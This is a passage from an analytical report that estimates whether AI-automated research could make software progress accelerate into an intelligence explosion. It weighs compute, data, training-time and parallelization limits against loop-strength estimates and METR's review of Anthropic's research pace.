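- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 after multiplication by labour's share, 1 − *γ*. Ho and Whitfill's calculation that cut the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 is this case, with *γ* at two thirds.
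- If *σ* is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling and no value of *r* is high enough. Progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case a human team of constant size would already be accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Google's DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). They compared the compute each company used per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of chips. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. Their estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

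But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models of the day, because an idea that improves a small model can fail in a large one. The relevant input would then be the number of such experiments rather than the total amount of computation. That number is research compute divided by the compute that one frontier training run takes. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate on this basis, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

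An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold relative to wages while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, so that an experiment the size of a frontier run becomes a hundred times more expensive. Suppose also that the laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they need computation, they have bought far more of something that got cheaper, as firms do with a substitute, whereas if they need frontier-sized experiments, they have kept paying for something that got more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it.

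Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. The first uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which shouldn't happen if its formula is right. The result also changes with the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards only, *σ* falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute another way puts *σ* below 1, at 0.89.

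The second estimate has a worse problem. The laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate's very close fit is less impressive than it looks.

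The main reply to the pessimistic result is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model would perform. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size are informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases and that more research could plausibly improve it.

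However, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for acceleration. The laboratory gets a one-time, thousandfold increase in experiments, but the number of researchers then keeps growing while the number of experiments stays the same. To escape this limit, AIs would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, for instance by learning from runs at a ten-thousandth of the frontier size and then at a hundred-thousandth. This might be difficult, because small experiments could easily lead researchers to undervalue a design like the transformer, whose efficiency gains appear mainly in large runs.

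More efficient training methods don't remove the limit by themselves either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they improve frontier models in the same proportion, so the next idea has to be tested on a stronger model. Research that needs few or no experiments, such as rewriting a program to produce the same output in fewer steps, is more likely to avoid the limit.

AI research probably contains both kinds of work, and automated researchers would presumably first use up the ideas that need little compute to test. Compute could then start to limit progress well after an acceleration had begun. It makes sense to keep two versions in the worksheet, one in which the estimates of *r* apply almost unchanged and one in which software progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down however many AI researchers there are.

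### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In the growth formula, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result, and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as greater efficiency, because he treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task.

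The next table applies his formula to an invented laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. It gives AI labour and total research output in units of one human researcher's work. It uses his baseline value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, which here is between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | With 90,000 | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
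| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 366,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 134 million |

The first row shows why efficiency alone is not enough. When AI can do only half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by less than 30%, and an unlimited amount adds little more. The 1,000 humans still have to do the other half, which limits total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

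The column for 9,000 researchers shows why greater capability is not enough on its own. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, learning to do 99% adds nothing, because the laboratory has the same amount of AI labour and only spreads it over more tasks. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and their progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns figure, analogous to *r*. Progress accelerates without outside help only if both figures exceed 1, and in the long run the lower figure determines the pace. The baseline for efficiency is 1.07, from the earlier table of estimates.

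Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories but published only the totals. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

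His calculation has four steps:

- Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days.
- An earlier study attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute, which doesn't grow in a software intelligence explosion.
- From the lengths of the tasks that METR timed, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires humans.
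- He compares the resulting rate with the growth of research staff and adjusts for how badly the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

The result is a capability return of 3.45. Each doubling of research divides the share of work that only humans can do by about 2.5 and raises the limit this work places on output about elevenfold. So the common objection that AI lacks some essential research skill looks weaker than the concern that the cost of running AI isn't falling fast enough.

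The capability return of 3.45 depends on thin data, though. Only 15 of METR's timed tasks take a human more than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours. The 60% figure therefore extrapolates from tasks that fill a working day or two to projects that last months. The elasticity of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, because no estimate exists for research tasks. Replacing either input with the most pessimistic value in Tadepalli's range lowers the capability return to about 1.4, and replacing both lowers it to about 0.5.

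METR's tasks are also tidier than real research because they have automatic scoring and a clearly defined goal, while deciding which problem a laboratory should work on next has neither. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A few such tasks would matter little if people could do them quickly, but they could hold back everything else if each took a week of a scarce expert's time.

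In the 200,000 random draws of Tadepalli's simulation, the outcomes were:

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability (a software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion. Different reasonable ranges would give a different share. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion happens, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

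The model leaves out both experiment compute and training compute, so anyone who takes the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates seriously should put the chance of an explosion below 49%.

The model may also understate how much AI could speed up research. In the model, an AI that became better than any human at choosing research directions would only be more efficient at that one task, even though its choices could make every experiment more valuable. The share of tasks that only humans can do also keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the model can't describe a laboratory that needs no humans.

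### Data

AI models learn from examples, and for most of the field's recent history those examples came from people, as internet text or expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Demonstrations are also limited, because people may be unable to show a model how to do something no person can do.

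Developers have partly got round the shortage of training data by letting models generate their own. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. No human has to write a solution, so the supply of examples grows with computation. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, which would make a shortage of data less serious.

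A model can learn from its own attempts only if something can tell the good ones from the bad. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. They conclude that training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. Feedback ranges from formal proof checkers, the most reliable source, to a model's opinion of its own work, the least reliable. When feedback is weak, a model can reinforce its own mistakes or produce less and less varied output.

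In one experiment in their survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs, a task where no program can check the answer. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while the gains in faithfulness to the original were limited and less consistent. A reader who saw only the final text might well have overestimated the improvement.

Chen and colleagues could survey only published work, and the leading companies don't publish much of what they do. Their conclusion is still a plausible guide to where the data limit would hold progress back. The limit is relatively mild for AI research, because an AI can change a training method, run it and observe whether the resulting model is better. It is much more severe in biology, where feedback comes from cells and patients and is slow, noisy and expensive.

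The data limit could therefore confine an explosion to certain fields without preventing it. AI might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and AI research while its knowledge of biology, manufacturing or politics grew only as fast as new evidence came in. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such "narrow" progress from progress in "broad" abilities that the wider economy can use. Rapid narrow progress alone would meet the definition of a software intelligence explosion, but the AI would be much less able to impose its will on anyone, except perhaps through computer networks.

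### Training runs and other steps that take time

Some steps in research take a fixed amount of time no matter how many researchers there are. The most important is probably the full training run. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month run, there can be at most four generations a year. Each could be a larger improvement than the last, because a faster research workforce would have more ideas ready by the time training started. But the old AIs would still be doing the research until the run finished.

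A laboratory can avoid some of this waiting by making improvements that don't require a new full training run. It can improve an existing model repeatedly with shorter rounds of further training, and it can install software that runs the same model more efficiently as soon as that software works. Chan and colleagues mention further training and more efficient training methods as possible workarounds, but they consider it unclear how much either can help.

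A laboratory can use more efficient training to finish sooner or to build a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Suppose its runs take twelve weeks and it makes training four times as efficient. It can then train a model of the old quality in three weeks, or spend twelve weeks on a model that would previously have needed four times the compute. Individual gains can also be small. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found algorithmic improvements in 2025 that cut the training time of language models by 1%, which saves about 20 hours on a twelve-week run.

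Long training runs matter most for the strong form of the claim, that an AI could go from human level to superintelligence within hours or days. Three-month runs are hard to reconcile with that speed unless almost all of the improvement comes from changes that don't need a full run. They are compatible with several years of progress in one year, since each run would only have to produce a larger improvement. How the time between generations affects the overall speed is a separate calculation.

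### How many researchers can work at once

Training runs are one case of a more general limit. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but a second research team that does exactly what the first does adds almost nothing, because an idea has to be discovered only once. Trammell (2026) argues from this, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

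The growth formula allows for some duplication through *λ*, but it assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

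Suppose a project contains 1,000 researcher-days of work. The team can divide 970 of them freely, but the other 30 must be done in order because each step depends on the one before. Ten researchers would finish in 127 days, a thousand would finish in about 31, and a million would still need 30.

Trammell identifies two limits of this kind in AI research. The first is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the technology improves, for example through faster chips. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

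He calls the means of overcoming these limits "parallelization technology". It includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many changes at once. Whether an explosion happens then depends partly on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on *r* still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
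- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model, but an estimate above 1 is no longer enough to establish one, because it comes from a period when research workforces grew much more slowly than they would after full automation. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has generally kept pace in the past, but that is weak evidence that it could keep pace with a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year.

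Copies of the same AI model can share code, notes and results without years of education, so switching from human to automated research could greatly increase the number of useful researchers in one step. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects future AI teams to be more varied than human ones, though he says today's are much less varied.

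Some early experimental evidence suggests that coordinating AI agents improves their results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents do research in parallel. On one set of tasks, the agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on AI chips. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those produced by agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared experience without specialised roles did worse than agents that had both. This shows that a team's organisation affects how much its members achieve, and that researchers can design better organisation. The experiments don't establish how many agents a laboratory could use before adding more stopped helping.

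Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model with less computation, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could then see how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. The limit on parallel work is a good reason to doubt very fast scenarios, but nobody can say where it lies until someone runs such experiments at scale.

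### How each brake would show itself

AI companies hold most of the evidence that would reveal these limits. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, want the companies to publish how they divide their research spending. They also want figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in the laboratories and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could use such figures to look for the following signs.

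| Possible brake | A sign that it is holding research back | A sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | The number of AI researchers soars, but useful findings increase only as fast as the chips for experiments | Smaller and smaller experiments correctly predict what works at full size |
| Tasks AI cannot do | AI gets much cheaper to run, but projects finish no sooner because they wait for the same few human tasks | Human hours per finished project keep falling, including hours spent choosing what to work on |
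| Data | Scores rise in mathematics and programming but level off where answers are hard to check | Training on checkable problems also improves work in fields such as biology |
| Training time | Large improvements arrive only when a full training run ends | Updates between full runs bring most of the improvement |
| Limits on parallel work | Adding agents to a project produces mostly duplicate results | The number of agents that a project can use grows as fast as the number available |

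If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers and gets little in return, the cause could be a shortage of experiments, a human bottleneck or poor coordination. The laboratory could find out which by changing one input at a time. It might give half of its teams, chosen at random, twice as many chips for experiments while keeping the number of agents and human staff the same. If those teams then make much faster progress than the others, a shortage of experiments was holding them back. If they don't, the next trial could add human hours instead. Whitfill and Wu plan to use randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution, instead of inferring it from companies' purchases.

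## Measuring how strong the process is now

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it, so some feedback exists. To judge the claim, we need to know how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026. They worked out how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimated that the feedback is a little over half that strength, and their figures suggest that it is growing. One of the figures comes from a poll of employees at a single company, so we go through the calculation step by step.

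### The 15% threshold

The feedback has three steps. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort makes the algorithms more efficient. Multiplying the strengths of the three steps gives the strength of the whole loop:

loop strength = *s* × *u* × *r*

- *s* is the number of points of capability that AI gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which is a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
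- *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point of capability.
- *r* is the returns to research effort, as before.

The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. One point is a small step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

For *r*, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. For *s*, they compare many models' scores with the compute used to train them and get about 6.5. They assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, so either adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

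The loop strength reaches 1 when *u* is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value of *u*, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gives

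*u* = ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

loop strength = 6.5 × 0.087 × 1 ≈ 0.56

Suppose someone finds a way to make AI training 10% more efficient. AI gains 0.6 points, research becomes about 5.5% more productive, and efficiency eventually rises by another 5.5%. The next round adds about 3%, and the rounds keep shrinking until the total gain is about 24%. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but efficiency then stops rising unless new ideas come from another source. If the loop strength were above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

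### How far the inputs could move the result

The table shows how the loop strength changes when one or two inputs change. The fourth row uses an invented value, and the others use figures that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| The original values | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
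| A gain in efficiency is worth half as many points as an equal gain in compute | 0.28 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to research labour, which is a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| A twofold gain that applies only to research labour | 0.09 |

The second row alone would reverse the conclusion. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of the main training run, while a 2026 estimate for the whole process of making a model is tenfold. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

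The value of *s* depends on treating efficiency and compute as interchangeable. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that many past improvements helped mainly in larger training runs, so a gain in efficiency might add fewer points on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that developers have had little reason to look for methods suited to fixed compute, because their compute kept growing. AIs that had to work with a fixed amount might find such methods.

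The weakest input is *u*. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research employees polled in March 2026. They estimated how much more they produced with the Claude Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the fourfold gain refers to Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

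Even an accurate figure for researchers' output would overstate *u*, because research effort also depends on the compute used for experiments. If salaries are a third of research costs and the companies spend their money sensibly, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The loop strength would have been about 0.26 in the first period and 1.06 in the second, but the average would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think that *u* is probably rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those two early models were hardly any use for research.

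### What the companies count

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. The best known is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase that Claude wrote, which rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. By then, the typical engineer there was merging eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

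Counting code can also overstate progress because coding is only part of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 20 days of coding. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 82.5 days and research speeds up by only 21%. Later figures have the same limitation. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a study of Anthropic's workforce in which engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. The researchers warn that more code is not necessarily better code. They also found that AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which suggests that human attention had become a bottleneck.

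*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale designed by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic estimated that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

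This is a large change in six months, but it is hard to tell from AI's share of the work how much faster the work is going. People at Anthropic also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A laboratory that kept its 100 human-led projects unchanged and added 35 AI-led clean-up jobs could also report that AI led 26% of its work, even if this barely sped up its next model.

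OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Such a system could save researchers a great deal of time, but the announcement doesn't give a value for *u*. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the writer Theo Jaffee took OpenAI's data to show that AI could not yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks.

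In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". That is a fair objection to treating the code figures as evidence of an AI that improves itself. But it doesn't show that the feedback is weak, because the formula applies equally to an AI that works alone and one that makes its human colleagues more productive.

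### An outside look at Anthropic's pace

The most direct evidence is a review of Anthropic's internal data that METR published in November 2026. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and examining results for unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3.

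METR guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. It ruled out faster growth of training compute as the cause. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, and little so far from AI working entirely alone. In informal polls on Slack, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If those answers were typical and accurate, much of the gain was lost between one person's work and a finished model, because the company's overall pace rose only modestly.

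METR's estimate and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues fit together better than they might seem to. A loop strength below 1 can't sustain acceleration by itself, but it can still speed up progress considerably while staff and chips keep growing. With a loop strength of 0.5, every ten points of capability that those outside inputs produce bring five more through the feedback, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. Progress eventually becomes twice as fast and then stays at that pace. In general, the pace rises by a factor of

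1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

if *r* is 1, the outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, and the loop strength has been constant for long enough. A speed-up of 1.9 times then corresponds to a loop strength of 0.47, and METR's overall range corresponds to 0.23 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the central figure falls to 0.42. These are rough numbers, because one year is too short for the pace to settle and the loop strength has probably been changing.

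The evidence behind METR's figure is hard to check. METR says that Anthropic, which was allowed to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

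The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, also reports the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than the models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because a company can also buy more compute for experiments and for running its AI researchers.

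Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction as METR's. A few days before the review came out, the company said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The wording implies that it did not think it had met the definition yet.

### Why Naam's gap is larger

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks the feedback is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. The corresponding figure for Cunningham and colleagues is about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56). Naam disputes only the explosion, and still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

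Much of the difference can come from the treatment of the reported fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, but they use it at face value to show that the loop falls short even on that generous assumption. They also say that total research output should rise less than researchers' productivity, but the 0.56 doesn't include that correction. Including it lowers the loop strength to 0.19, so the loop would have to be 5.3 times stronger. If the true gain for researchers is also twofold rather than fourfold, the loop would have to be 10.7 times stronger. These two corrections reproduce Naam's range almost exactly, although his own model may reach it differently.

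Naam's reasons support such corrections. As Noahpinion summarises them, AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in capability yields less additional speed, and further acceleration would take exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find from spending data that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

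Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's review is evidence against that, at least for one company. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. The bottom of METR's range is slightly above 25%. But METR used Anthropic's internal index of model ability, which is a weaker basis than a public index.

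For the third row of the worksheet, a reasonable present estimate of loop strength is about 0.2 to 0.7. It could be above 1 if the highest estimates of software efficiency growth are right. The direction of change is clearer than the level, since survey figures, automation shares and the measured pace of progress all rose during 2026. Chan and colleagues likewise think the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

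### A one-time jump can look like an explosion

A year of faster progress doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster. Suppose a laboratory's research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, with *λ* and *β* at 1. It then adopts a tool that doubles its researchers' productivity but never improves. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before, and someone who measured only those first months would see a large acceleration. But the laboratory also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth is only 20% above its old rate after one year and 6% above it after two. In the long run, the laboratory stays about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been without the tool.

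Some gains end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. Other gains end because AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls to 55% of the original. Eliminating that step's cost entirely would lower the total only to 50%, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

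METR found signs of this in a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that developers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that their own labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns on that labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the level at which they stall is uncertain.

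Progress can also be slow at first even when the loop strength is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows this with a model that compares the feedback from each gain with the growing difficulty of research. When the loop strength is just above 1, the extra growth is too small to distinguish from ordinary progress. A laboratory with enough people and chips can progress very quickly even when the loop strength is below 1. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the process is amplifying itself.

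A better test would follow several generations of models. After each release, a laboratory could randomly assign some teams the new model and others the previous one, then compare how much finished research they produced. If one extra ECI point added 5% to research output in one generation, 9% in the next and 14% in the one after, the feedback would be approaching the threshold even if the overall pace had barely changed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), suggests signs outsiders can watch, including combined benchmark scores, AI revenue and the price of compute, which should rise if better algorithms make each chip more valuable. These signs are useful for detecting acceleration but less useful for identifying its cause.

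### Narrow progress and broad progress

The loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe includes only the narrow abilities that help to find better algorithms. Progress in those abilities could therefore accelerate while broader abilities fell behind.

Suppose that successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take six, five and four months, and add four, three and two points to an index of broad ability. Efficiency is then accelerating, but growth in broad ability is slowing, from 0.67 points a month during the first doubling to 0.6 during the second and 0.5 during the third. A shortage of real-world data could have this effect.

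The largest gains Anthropic reports are narrow in this sense. The company tests each new Claude model by having it rewrite the training code of a small AI model to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled human takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the score are fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

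In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tested judgement, using moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Mythos Preview saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged that step better than the human's in 64% of 129 cases. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The first result is good evidence that newer models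 choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

METR's review covers improvement on well-specified tasks, and METR warned that an index of easily checked work may exaggerate the real gain. The pace of improvement on that index could double while the pace at which AI gets better at running a company or treating patients changes less. Narrow progress might still lead to improvement in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimising for benchmarks, discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning after its release. AI could then improve quickly in fields where data are scarce, including fields where nobody had tried to improve it.

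## Working out how fast and how far software progress would go

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, but the whole process could still take two months or twenty years. To estimate the total time, we also need to know how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one gets.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues do this calculation for a laboratory where AI does all the research. They use Ho and Whitfill's averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which make *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the pace of progress by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

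The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The table shows how the 17 months divide up.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace compared with the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
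| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 2.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 8.7 |

The laboratory reaches the tenfold pace only at the end. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the average speed-up over the period is 2.3. For roughly the first ten months, the acceleration would be hard to distinguish from a good year of ordinary progress. The last five doublings take less than five months, compared with almost two years at today's pace, and that stretch fits the definition of an intelligence explosion.

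The result depends heavily on *r*. With the chess estimate of 0.83 and *β* unchanged, *λ* is 0.84 and each doubling takes about 13% longer than the last. Nine doublings take 68 months, and by the end progress runs at about a third of its original pace. The next table shows the results for other estimates from the literature, all with *β* at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
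|---|---|---|
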